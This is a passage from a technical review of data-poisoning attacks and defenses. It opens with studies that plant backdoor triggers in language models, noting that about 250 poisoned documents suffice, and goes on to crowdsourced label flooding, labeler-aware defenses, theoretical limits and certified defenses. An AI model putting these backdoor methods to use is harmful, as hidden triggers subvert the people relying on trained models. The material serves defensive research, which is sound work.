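Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training text, and counted the attack as successful if the finished model also produced gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every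 model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This result is about planted triggers. Souly and colleagues wanted the models to behave normally without the trigger, and the models did, so a degradation curve based on ordinary test accuracy would have stayed flat while the attack succeeded. To measure a trigger's effect, an experimenter needs to plot the *attack success rate* on the vertical axis instead. This is the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behavior the attacker wanted.

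Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy would miss such an attack. In their model of a two-class task, a small amount of poison makes one class slightly easier to classify and the other slightly harder. These effects nearly cancel, so accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned fraction. The attacker can also make up for a smaller fraction with a stronger, more conspicuous trigger. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong against a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong against one that learns its own features. Their theory assumes unlimited data, so it treats poison as a fraction of the data and can't show that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

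The count probably matters for triggers because honest data almost never contains the trigger. The attacker supplies nearly all the examples that do, however large the dataset is, and needs only enough of them for the model to learn the pattern. False labels meant to lower general accuracy have to outweigh honest labels on similar items, so the attacker needs more of them as the number of honest labels grows.

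Even for triggers, 250 isn't a universal number. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a trigger in models that act as agents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after the last stage of training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. Each rate had only one training run. If the amount of training text stays the same, a lower rate also means fewer poisoned documents, so the trigger may have failed at the lower rates because either the count or the fraction was too low.

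Adding correctly labeled data can even make a trigger more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s. They then added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. Although the attacker's share of the labels fell, the network now classified 60.5% of the new patched pictures as 7s.

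Originally, every picture of the digits 0 to 4 in the network's training data had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could link that label to the shapes of the digits instead of to the patch. The new pictures had correct labels, which ruled out using the shapes to predict 7. They probably also improved the network's general accuracy, since it had never been trained on a correct label for any of those digits. If so, the same correct labels made the learner look better on accuracy but worse on another measure.

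Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. In one experiment with 30,000 training examples, a trigger that made the model answer in German worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. The number of poisoned examples mattered too. In an experiment that planted a 19th-century persona, 600 poisoned examples mixed with 20,000 clean ones produced the persona in 77.3% of responses to the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size, the persona appeared in 7.7% of responses.

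An experimenter can find out whether to measure an attack by the number of false labels or by their share of all labels by varying the honest and adversarial labels separately. Dawson and Polikar's MNIST experiment kept the honest labels fixed at 9,000, so the number and share of false labels rose together, and the resulting curve doesn't show which one mattered. They could repeat the flood with 45,000 honest labels. If a learner that failed at 9,000 false labels in the first experiment failed at about 45,000 in the second, the share would be the right unit, whereas if it still failed at 9,000, the number would be. For attacks on general accuracy, the share seems more likely to fit.

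## Experiments that ran both attacks on the same learners

Dawson and Polikar ran data flooding and the multiple-adversaries attack against the same learners, which makes their 2021 experiments the most direct comparison of the two attacks. They tested three existing algorithms for noisy labels, all using pooled training, and their own labeler-aware method.

### The simulated crowds

All the labelers were neural networks. Dawson and Polikar trained each one on a small random sample of correctly labeled images, removed those images from the pool, and had the network label a random portion of the rest. No image got two labels. MNIST labelers trained on 200 images each and had a natural error of about 7.6%. House numbers are harder to read, so SVHN labelers needed 20,000 images each to reach a natural error of about 9%. Good-faith labelers gave their best guess, and adversaries gave their second-best.

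| Experiment | Good-faith labelers | Adversarial labelers | Largest label share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, flood | 9, with 1,000 labels each | 1, with 0 to 49,000 labels | 84% |
| SVHN, flood | 4, with 20,000 labels each | 1, with 0 to 424,000 labels | 84% |
| MNIST, multiple adversaries | 10 down to 1, with 5,800 labels each | 0 to 9, with 5,800 labels each | 90% |
| SVHN, multiple adversaries | 5 down to 1, with 100,000 labels each | 0 to 4, with 100,000 labels each | 80% |

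The adversaries did not coordinate, and their second guesses often differed. Dawson and Polikar list the labels that three adversaries gave to ten MNIST images. The three never all chose the same digit, but on five images two of them did. A similar sample from SVHN has the same counts. The MNIST images must have been unusually hard, since seven good-faith networks mislabeled them about half the time, so adversaries may agree more or less often on ordinary images.

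### Three learners that pool the labels

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) is the first of the existing algorithms. It splits the training examples by their loss, keeping the labels of those with low losses and using those with high losses as unlabeled images. It trains two networks at once, and each uses the split made by the other so that it doesn't confirm its own mistakes.

SEAL (self-evolution average label), from *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020), records a network's predictions for each image throughout training and averages them. It then trains a new network using these averages instead of the original labels, and can repeat the process. Dawson and Polikar used ten rounds on MNIST and three on SVHN.

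The third algorithm, PLC (progressive label correction), trains a network on the given labels for a warm-up period. It then replaces labels where the network most confidently predicts a different one, and gradually extends the corrections to less confident predictions.

All three algorithms rely on the network being right more often than the labels it disagrees with. That assumption is reasonable for the noise their developers had in mind. *SELC* (2022), a later method of the same type, describes SEAL's test noise as falling mostly on hard images and PLC's as falling near the boundary between classes. A network can learn from the easy images and use what it learned to correct the labels on the hard ones, but an adversary who lies about every image mislabels the easy ones too.

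When a flood supplies 84% of the labels, the network will probably learn the adversary's answers first. The honest labels would then have high losses, so DivideMix would discard them, while SEAL and PLC would overwrite them with false ones. Dawson and Polikar didn't report which labels each algorithm kept or changed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### A model of each labeler

Dawson and Polikar's own method has three stages. The largest MNIST flood, with 58,000 images and ten labelers, is a convenient example.

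In the first stage, the method trains a separate model to imitate each labeler. An honest labeler's model learns from that person's 1,000 labels and from the other 57,000 images without their labels. Dawson and Polikar used a different semi-supervised algorithm for each dataset. For SVHN they used FixMatch, which takes a network's confident prediction for a slightly altered image and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered version. The adversary's model learns from 49,000 false labels and becomes good at imitating the adversary's false labeling. The method doesn't try to prevent this because it cannot yet identify the adversary.

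In the second stage, each model labels every image its labeler never saw. Each image then has one real label and nine synthetic ones, for a total of 580,000 labels. The OpinionRank algorithm combines the ten labels for each image into one. In the third stage, DivideMix trains a classifier on the combined labels to deal with the remaining honest mistakes.

The synthetic labels make it possible to compare labelers who never labeled the same image, but they add no new information about the images. The nine honest models still depend on 9,000 honest labels, and if they misclassify an unclear digit in the same way, the vote will be wrong.

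### How OpinionRank weights the votes

Dawson and Polikar introduced OpinionRank in a separate 2021 paper, which treats agreement between two labelers as a recommendation. For each digit, say 4, the algorithm turns every label into an answer to the question "is this a 4?" Let a_ij be the fraction of images on which labelers i and j give the same answer. The algorithm turns these fractions into probabilities,

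C_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_k exp(a_ik),

and finds weights v, adding up to one, that satisfy

v_j = Σ_i v_i C_ij.

So a labeler gets a high weight by agreeing with others who have high weights. Google's PageRank uses the same idea to rank web pages by their links. A digit's score for an image is the total weight of the labelers who chose that digit, and the image gets the digit with the highest score as its label.

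Since a_ij is between 0 and 1, none of these weights can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. In the MNIST flood they differ much less. Two honest labelers with 7.6% natural error agree on "is this a 4?" about 97% of the time, and an honest labeler and the adversary still agree about 80% of the time, because both answer "no" for most images. If the models imitate their labelers perfectly, the adversary ends up with about 9% of the total weight, compared with 10% in an equal vote. So the protection comes almost entirely from giving each labeler one vote rather than from reducing the adversary's weight.

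OpinionRank assumes that the average labeler does better than guessing. Its developers compared it with GLAD on simulated yes-or-no questions. GLAD is an older algorithm that estimates each labeler's skill and each item's difficulty. They drew the labelers' skills from a distribution in which about 16% were worse than guessing. With enough labelers, both algorithms got over 99% of the answers right, and both clearly beat a plain majority vote. OpinionRank did better than GLAD when there were few labelers.

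### Results

As the flood grew, DivideMix, SEAL and PLC failed on both datasets, while the three-stage method withstood even the largest flood. Dawson and Polikar published these results only as curves, and they don't state in the text the label share at which each algorithm failed.

The most informative comparison is between DivideMix on its own and DivideMix as the third stage of the new method. DivideMix failed when it was given the raw labels on its own, but stayed accurate when it was given the filtered labels as the third stage. Without that stage, Dawson and Polikar's method still resisted the adversary, but natural error lowered its accuracy.

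In pooled training, the adversary with 49,000 labels has 84% of the influence. The three-stage method limits the same adversary to one vote in ten, and submitting more labels only makes the adversary's model imitate the adversary more closely. The largest flood also gives each honest labeler's model 57,000 unlabeled images to learn from, compared with 8,000 when there is no flood.

The multiple-adversaries attack adds votes as well as labels. Here the three-stage method withstood a larger fraction of adversarial labelers than the other algorithms did, but it too failed once there were enough of them. (The honest labels also became fewer as the attack grew, so not all of the lost accuracy is due to false labels.)

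To estimate roughly where the method should break down, suppose all ten votes count equally and A of the labelers are adversaries. The right digit then gets 0.924 × (10 − A) votes on average. If all the adversaries choose the same wrong digit, they outvote the honest labelers once A reaches 5. If only half of them agree on the most popular wrong digit, A must reach 7. On SVHN, which had five labelers, these thresholds are 3 and 4. Each additional adversary on SVHN raises the adversaries' share of the labelers by 20 percentage points, so the experiment could locate the breakdown point only roughly.

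The flood result also depends on the adversary using a single account. If the adversary splits the flood among 49 Sybil accounts, the method trains 49 models on the adversary's data, and those models have 49 of the 58 votes.

### Comparisons that are missing

Dawson and Polikar didn't test the quota, the obvious alternative to the three-stage method. With a limit of 1,000 labels per person, the largest MNIST flood would leave 10,000 labels with a noise rate of about 17%, which DivideMix might well handle on its own. Like the three-stage method, a quota requires a record of who labeled what, but it doesn't need ten extra models. The flooding experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping that record, but much weaker evidence that a collector needs the three-stage method to benefit from it.

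A quota has no effect when all labelers give the same number of labels, as they did in the multiple-adversaries runs. In that case, it isn't obvious why a labeler-aware method should do better than pooled training. Each simulated labeler always gives the same answer to the same image, so among the pooled labels for very similar images, each answer appears in proportion to the number of labelers who would give it. An ideal pooled learner would pick the most common answer, as would an equal vote among the labelers. The advantage that Dawson and Polikar observed must come from the way real algorithms fall short of this ideal, for example by overwriting honest labels when false ones are common.

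Dawson and Polikar didn't test an ordinary network, with no special treatment of noise, under the same attacks. That comparison would help because algorithms designed for noisy labels don't always improve on ordinary training. In tests reported in *SELC*, a few of them did worse when the noise was heavy. DivideMix, SEAL and PLC may have been unusually fragile, in which case the gap between them and the new method overstates the value of knowing who gave each label.

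The training settings are a smaller concern. Dawson and Polikar saved computing time by shortening the training of DivideMix and PLC to 30 passes through the data, after longer training brought no improvement in preliminary runs. The shorter training seems unlikely to explain a collapse.

### Backdoors from several contributors

A year later, *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) adapted the method to backdoors. The contributors in its experiments supplied the images as well as the labels. Of the five contributors, one to three were adversaries, each providing 10% of the training data. Each adversary added a conspicuous mark to all its images and labeled them as one target class. The honest contributors supplied equal shares of the remaining data and, unlike the simulated labelers in the 2021 experiments, made no mistakes.

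As before, the defender trained a semi-supervised model for each contributor. All five models classified each new image and OpinionRank combined their answers, so there was no final classifier. The table gives the accuracy with one adversary, including on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. "Triggered" images are test images to which the researchers added the adversary's mark.

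| Dataset | Pooled training, ordinary images | Pooled training, triggered images | Labeler-aware, ordinary images | Labeler-aware, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 9.81% | 97.58% | 97.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.28% | 12.29% | 93.40% | 93.41% |
| GTSRB | 93.50% | 0.48% | 98.06% | 97.59% |

The pooled network's 9.81% accuracy on MNIST means the attack on it worked almost perfectly. The adversary's target was the digit 0, and about that share of the test images are zeros, so the network was right only when the adversary's answer was correct. With labeler-aware training, the mark made almost no difference on any of the datasets.

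The defense lowered accuracy on ordinary MNIST images by about 1.5 percentage points. It appears to have raised accuracy on the other two datasets, but the comparison there isn't fair, because the defended system used five networks of a different design and a different training algorithm. Dawson and colleagues didn't compare the defense with any other backdoor defense.

These results are stronger evidence for modeling each labeler separately than the flooding experiment is. A quota would be useless here because each adversary gave only 10% of the data, while each honest contributor gave at least 22.5%. Weighting contributors equally would double a lone adversary's influence to 20%. The attack succeeds in pooled training because every marked image comes from the adversary. With a separate model for each contributor, only the adversary's model learns to connect the mark with the false label,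 and the other four models outvote it.

The same reasoning applies to the adversary who gave few labels overall but most of the labels on phishing messages. In a vote among ten labeler models, that adversary would have one vote. But the other nine models would each have to learn to recognize phishing from about ten examples, which may be too few.

The defense still worked with three adversaries, who made up 60% of the contributors. Accuracy on triggered images was between 94% and 96% on MNIST, about 93% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on GTSRB. But the MNIST results had become unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of ±5.8 points for accuracy on ordinary images.

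The three adversaries outnumbered the two honest contributors but failed to win the vote because each had its own mark and target class. No wrong answer was assured of more than one dishonest vote, and the two honest models usually agreed. Three adversaries who shared a mark and a target would have had three of the five votes. They could also have made the attack less conspicuous by marking only some of their images and labeling the rest correctly, so that their models voted honestly on images without the mark. Dawson and colleagues tested neither variation, nor did they test an attacker who tries to mislead the honest contributors' models through the unlabeled images that all the models share.

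### Small contributors and real crowds

The multiple-adversaries runs of 2021 had several adversaries, as the definition requires, but each adversary gave a large number of labels, 5,800 on MNIST or 100,000 on SVHN. The honest labelers in the flooding runs gave at least 1,000 labels each. That is realistic for a small hired team, such as the 22 people in the Mount Fuji project, who averaged nearly 1,100 labels. But the runs give little evidence about a public crowd in which thousands of people give ten labels each.

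Modeling a labeler from ten labels is much harder. Ten random MNIST images contain about 6.5 different digits on average, and the chance that they include all ten is less than one in 2,500. A model trained on them may have no example of how that person labels a 4. Computation is also a problem, because the method trains a separate model for each labeler, or 1,000 models for 1,000 people. Dawson and Polikar acknowledge this and point out that the models can be trained in parallel.

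A collector could combine small labelers into random groups of 100 and train one model per group. But if 30% of the labelers are adversaries, about 30% of each group will be too, and its model will make much the same mistakes as a model trained on the pooled labels.

Simulated labelers are also more consistent than people, because a network's skill is the same on the last image as on the first. The simulated adversaries never gave honest labels to earn trust, and they didn't choose which images to label. Random assignment matters to the method because a model of one labeler can predict that person's answers to other people's images only if those images are similar to the ones the person labeled.

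Dawson and Polikar had a limited choice of datasets. In 2021 they tried CIFAR-10 but found it too small, because training reasonably accurate labelers left too few images to train the learners. They also considered Clothing1M, a million clothing pictures from shop websites, and WebVision, about 2.4 million pictures from Flickr and Google. Neither dataset includes a record of who gave each label. WebVision's developers used crowdworkers to check the labels of its validation and test images, but the record of who gave which label is gone for those images too.

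Dawson (2023), in the doctoral dissertation *A General Model for Noisy Labels in Machine Learning*, calls the general approach "labeler-aware learning" and states that it "retains its full learning capabilities" under extreme and even adversarial noise. The 2021 results support something close to this claim for floods from a single account, but contradict it for the multiple-adversaries attack, where the method failed along with all the others.

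### Newer learners

DivideMix, SEAL and PLC date from 2020 and 2021, and learners for noisy labels have improved since. Del Tufo, Dawson and Polikar (2025) returned to the problem in the conference paper *Labeler-Dependent Noise with Adversarial Awareness*, but much recent work on noisy labels still treats each example separately and ignores who labeled it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*. For each training example, it computes a margin, which is the probability the network assigns to the given label minus the highest probability it assigns to any other label. It then adds a term to the training objective that gives more weight to examples with large margins. In a test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, 20% of the labels were wrong. After the early part of training, more than 78% of the examples that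 the method gave low weight were mislabeled. Across three image datasets with the same share of wrong labels, it raised the accuracy of four standard training methods by an average of 1.58 percentage points.

The main experiments treated the labels as one dataset, with artificial errors in up to 40% of them or real human mistakes at similar rates. A flood would probably turn this method against the honest labelers too, because their labels would have the small margins. *LANE* (Sosea and Caragea, 2026) also reduces the weight of individual examples that seem mislabeled, when classifying text, so it may have the same weakness.

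*When Annotators Disagree* does use differences between labelers, by estimating their error rate from how often they agree and adjusting the training to match. But its method needs several labels per item, and every image in Dawson and Polikar's experiments had only one. Running the newer learners on the 2021 attacks would be fairly easy, since Dawson and Polikar describe in detail how they generated their labels. Until someone does, these experiments show only that pooled training failed with three particular algorithms.

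## What can be guaranteed at a given adversarial share

Dawson and Polikar tested four methods against two particular attacks. A proof can cover every attack of a given size, including untried ones. The best-known limit from such proofs is an adversarial share of one half.

Suppose ten labelers sort messages into "spam" and "not spam". Five always agree with one another, and the other five always give the opposite answer. The dataset is the same whichever group is honest, so a learner with no other information produces the same classifier in both cases. If that classifier is 95% accurate when the first group is honest, it is 5% accurate when the second group is. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) describes the same symmetry for estimating an average. If half the data is fake and looks like a shifted copy of the real data, nothing in the data shows which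 half is real. Only outside information can show which half to trust, such as a few messages whose correct labels the developer already knows.

The argument holds only if adversaries are as consistent as the honest labelers. Adversaries who answer at random don't form a rival group, which is why Rolnick and colleagues' network could learn from data with 100 random labels for every correct one. So no learner can be guaranteed to withstand every attack at a share of one half, but a learner's breakdown point in an experiment may be higher if the attack is weak.

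In pooled training, the one-half limit applies to the adversarial share of labels, which one flooder can exceed alone. If the learner instead treats each labeler as a unit, the limit applies to the adversarial share of labelers, and a flooder needs accomplices or Sybil accounts to reach it.

### Limits for pooled labels

An adversary who controls a share a of the labels can do lasting damage even when a is much less than half. Theorists usually study this in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where the learner must find, with high probability, a rule whose error on new items is below a target ε, whatever mix of items it faces.

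Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who supplies a random fraction a of the examples and chooses both the items and the labels. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below about

a/(1 − a),

no matter how many examples or how much computing power it has. This is the ratio of adversarial to honest labels, which also appears in Dekel and Shamir's bound. At a label share of 10%, it is about 11%.

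The proof constructs two rules that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose two rules for a spam filter agree on everything except invoices, which make up a fraction ε of honest examples. The adversary supplies only mislabeled invoices. Correctly labeled invoices then make up (1 − a)ε of the dataset, and mislabeled ones make up a. The two shares are equal when ε = a/(1 − a), so the dataset looks the same whichever rule is right. A learner that picks the wrong rule misclassifies every invoice. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both counts grow together.

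Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, studied an adversary who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. If this adversary controls a share a of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below 2a. For example, if invoices make up 20% of the examples, an adversary who controls 10% can change the labels on half of the invoices, so that the learner sees equal numbers of right and wrong labels and can't tell which are right.

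This attack changes no items, but the adversary must choose which ones to mislabel. It also works when no single kind of item is common. In an example by Diochnos, the adversary flips slightly more than half of the labels in each of many small groups of items, and the learner gets all of those groups wrong.

The limits disappear if the adversary controls only labels and can't choose the items. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan for this case, in which each example independently has a probability a of getting its label from the adversary. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. For any a below one half, its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

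2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2a)²),

where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 14,000 labels when a is close to zero, 88,000 when a is 30%, and 1.4 million when a is 45%.

The adversary can't do better by lying only some of the time. Each correct label it gives in place of a false one removes one disagreement from the correct rule's total and at most one from any other rule's total.

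Sloan's theorem assumes two classes, a correct rule among the candidates, and honest labelers who make no mistakes. If honest labelers get a random 7.6% of items wrong, the limit on the share of adversarial labels falls from 50% to about 46%. The theorem bounds the number of labels needed, not the computing time, and finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take impractically long. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to handle random label errors at any rate below one half, but that adversarial errors are much harder to handle.

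An adversary who controls 10% of the labels can force an error of 20% if they choose which items to mislabel, but can't stop the error from approaching zero if they have to label whatever arrives. This is a strong argument for assigning items at random.

### A factor of two from randomized answers

The limits of a/(1 − a) and 2a apply to rules that always give the same answer to the same item. A randomized rule could call each invoice spam with probability one half. It would then be wrong on half of the invoices whichever candidate rule is right, whereas a fixed rule could be wrong on all of them. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) worked out how much randomizing can lower the guaranteed error in general, settling a question open since 1999. The table gives the lowest error that a learner with unlimited data can guarantee when a is 10%.

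| What the adversary can do | Fixed answers | Randomized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose labels for random items | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Choose labels and which items to mislabel | 20% | 10% |
| Choose items and labels in a random tenth of the examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| See all the data, then replace any tenth of it | 20% | 15% |

The 15% falls to 10% if the learner has a clean sample of unlabeled items somewhat larger than the labeled dataset. Collectors who supply the items usually have such a sample. Blanc also shows that a rule with fixed answers can do about as well as a randomized one when no single item makes up much of the data, as with photographs. The improvement is modest, since a filter that gets half of all invoices wrong is still useless for invoices.

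These are limits for the best possible learner, and an actual defense may do much worse. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) studied training methods that combine the examples' influence using a geometric median or by clipping large contributions. He proved that, with H honest and P poisoned examples, poisoners can hold a linear or logistic regression at any parameter values they choose once the model has at least 169(H/P)² parameters. If about 1% of the data is poisoned, that is 1.7 million parameters. The theorem requires a very large dataset and poisoners who can design the items. Hoang estimates that false labels alone do less harm by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, or about 1,300 in this example.

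### Using the record of who labeled what

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that a learner can overcome the limits for pooled data if it knows which examples came from which source and fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. In their model, N labelers, k of them honest, supply m labeled examples each, so the adversaries' labeler share is q = (N − k)/N. Honest examples all come from the same distribution. The adversaries may invent items as well as labels, may collude, and know both the honest data and the learning algorithm.

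The algorithm begins by measuring how different any two labelers are. Let R_i(h) be the fraction of labeler i's examples that a rule h gets wrong. The *discrepancy* between labelers i and j is the largest gap that any candidate rule produces:

d(i, j) = max over h of |R_i(h) − R_j(h)|.

Two honest labelers with many examples have a discrepancy near zero, because every rule does about equally well on both sets. If one labeler reverses every label, the correct rule has an error rate of 0 on the honest set and 1 on the reversed set, so the discrepancy is 1. The two labelers don't need to share any items.

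The algorithm then keeps each labeler whose discrepancy with at least half of the other labelers is below a threshold. Finally, it trains as usual on all the data from the labelers it kept.

Honest labelers pass this filter because most of the others are honest too. An adversary can pass only by being close to at least one honest labeler, since the other adversaries are too few to make up half. Every rule then scores about as well on the adversary's examples as on honest ones, so including them does little harm. The filter doesn't have to catch every adversary, and it can be run without knowing how many there are.

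The result is a guarantee that the learner's error exceeds that of the best candidate rule by at most roughly

1/√(km) + q/√m,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual uncertainty from having only km honest examples. The second comes from adversaries who stay just inside the threshold. Honest labelers with m examples each differ by about 1/√m through chance alone, so the threshold can't be stricter than that, and a fraction q of the labelers can use this slack to push the result in one direction.

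If the adversary can inspect everyone's data before deciding whom to corrupt, Konstantinov and colleagues can prove only a weaker bound, with the fourth root of q in place of q. They suspect this is a weakness of their proof.

Their Theorem 2 applies to any learner that merges all the sources before training, however robust the training is. For some distribution and some adversary, the learner's error exceeds q/(8(1 − q)) with probability greater than 1/20. If the adversary controls 30% of the labelers (q = 0.3), this bound is 5.4%, and it doesn't shrink as the data grows. Merging the data therefore loses the guarantee, even though the adversary is confined to a fixed set of labelers.

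This doesn't contradict Sloan's theorem, because the adversary in Theorem 2 can also change the items. So the record of who labeled what is most valuable when contributors bring their own items, as users do when they report spam. When the collector hands out items at random, pooled training has its own guarantee as long as the adversarial share of labels stays below one half. A flood breaks that condition, so the record is essential with randomly assigned items too.

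### Why more people may not help

The term q/√m depends on the number of labels per person but not on the number of people. Suppose 30% of labelers are adversarial and the collector has 10,000 labels. If ten people give 1,000 labels each, the two terms are about 0.012 and 0.009. If 1,000 people give ten labels each, the first term is the same but the second is 0.095. Recruiting 99,000 more people who give ten labels each would reduce the first term to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged.

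A version of the invoice example shows that the problem is real and not just the result of a loose upper bound. Suppose everybody submits ten labeled messages, and invoices make up 5.4% of honest messages. About 43% of honest labelers then have at least one invoice, and they make up 30% of all labelers. The adversaries, also 30% of all labelers, each submit as many invoices as these honest labelers do, but with the opposite label. The remaining 40% have no invoices. Two equally large groups therefore disagree about invoices and nothing else distinguishes them, so a learner can do no better than guess, even with a million labelers.

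When each person contributes more labels, more of the honest labelers will have labeled an invoice, so the same attack works only on rarer kinds of message.

| Labels per labeler | Largest share of honest messages on which the attack forces a guess, at a labeler share of 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.56% |
| 1,000 | 0.056% |

With one label per person, the record of who labeled what adds nothing, and the result is exactly Kearns and Li's limit. Konstantinov and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives a similar lower bound on error for any nontrivial set of candidate rules. If a fraction q of labelers are adversarial and each labeler gives m labels, then for some distribution and some adversary, the error exceeds q/(8m) more than one time in 20, however many labelers there are. With ten labels each and 30% of labelers adversarial, the bound is only 0.4%, so the constant in the theorem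 is probably far from the best possible.

The attack depends on adversaries who can supply invoices whenever they like. If the collector assigned the messages, most of the labels on invoices would come from honest people, and recruiting more people would help.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that all sources are the same size, so it doesn't cover data flooding. A quota can restore the assumption, but a very low one has a drawback, because a limit of ten labels per person would put everyone in the second row of the table above.

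The constants are also large. With ten labelers, three of them adversarial, and 1,000 labels each, the full bound at 95% confidence allows at least 42 percentage points of extra error, before counting the terms for the complexity of the rules. That is close to no guarantee in a two-class task where guessing gives an error of 50%. Reducing this to about four points would take 100,000 labels per person. The formula is better evidence that more labels per person and fewer adversaries help than it is of how accurate a particular classifier will be.

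The filter would be hard to run with neural networks. For each pair of labelers, it has to find the rule whose error rates on their examples differ most, and 1,000 labelers make 499,500 pairs. Konstantinov and colleagues state that their analysis ignores the computation required. A network flexible enough to memorize every label could also get all of one honest labeler's examples right and all of another's wrong, giving the two a discrepancy of 1. The theorem requires candidate rules simple enough to prevent this once m is large.

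Honest people also differ more than the model allows. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao about honest sources that label different kinds of items but agree on the correct labels. In that setting, a learner can find a good rule for each source despite the adversaries, but can't reliably find one rule that works for all of them.

### Certificates from separately trained models

Another approach gives the prediction for each test item its own *certificate*, a proof that no attack up to a certain size could have changed it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into groups, trains one model on each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A formula assigns each example to a group based only on that example's contents, so a false example can affect only one model.

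Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, and 35 answer "cat", 14 "dog" and 1 "fox". At worst, a corrupted group turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 21 by two. After ten such changes, "cat" still wins by 25 to 24. In general, the number of corrupted groups that the vote can withstand is half the lead, rounded down (with a small adjustment for how the system breaks ties). The certificate shows that the answer would have been the same if up to ten corrupted groups had contained clean data, but that answer could still be wrong.

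Levine and Feizi assign examples to groups individually, which is a poor defense against a flood. Spread over 50 groups, the adversary's 49,000 labels would average about 980 per group, compared with 180 honest ones, and every model would be corrupt. The same theorem suggests a better arrangement for crowdsourcing, which is to put all of a labeler's work in the same group. Each adversary can then corrupt only one model, however many labels they give, and a vote of 35 to 14 to 1 among the 50 models is safe from any ten adversarial labelers.

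The contributor-aware defense of Dawson, Umer and Polikar has nearly this form, with five models voting. If it gave them equal votes and trained them on entirely separate data, a unanimous answer would be safe from any two corrupt contributors. It lacks this guarantee because the models share unlabeled images and OpinionRank's weights depend on how all of them answer, so one contributor could influence the other models' votes.

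In the version of their method for false labels, Levine and Feizi share unlabeled images across groups. This is safe when the adversary can change only labels and the division into groups ignores the labels. For at least half of the test images, this version guaranteed the same answer after any 600 changes to the training labels on MNIST and any 300 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on MNIST without an attack was over 93%. When the adversary could add or remove whole images, the method could guarantee the answers for half of the test images against 500 changes on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10.

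These certificates cover at most 1% of the training labels, far less than one half. They also require a lot of computation and data. A vote can withstand at most half as many corrupted groups as it has models, so a certificate against 600 changes needs at least 1,200 models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such methods may have to train thousands of models, run all of them for every prediction, and collect thousands of times as much data as a single classifier needs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that accuracy without an attack fell as the number of groups rose, because each model had fewer labels. Training the models on their own predicted labels generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

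There may be no way to do much better against a worst-case adversary. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If a task requires 1,000 examples and the collector has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that if the conjecture is true, voting among separately trained models is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

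A certificate based on labelers is weaker when each person contributes only a few labels. If 1,000 people give ten labels each, the collector might form 50 groups of 20 people. A certificate against ten corrupted groups is then guaranteed to cover only ten adversaries, or 1% of the labelers. If 30% of the labelers were adversarial, almost every group would contain some. Sybil accounts cause the same problem, and at the 8 cents per phone check that Min reported, the 11 accounts needed to exceed the certificate's limit would cost less than a dollar.

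But an attacker might need more than 11 accounts in practice, because the standard certificate assumes that a single false label can change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many labels an adversary would have to flip to change each model's vote, and then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flipped labels than 1,000 models certified under the standard assumption. The exact calculation is for idealized, infinitely wide networks, and it covers changed labels but not added examples.

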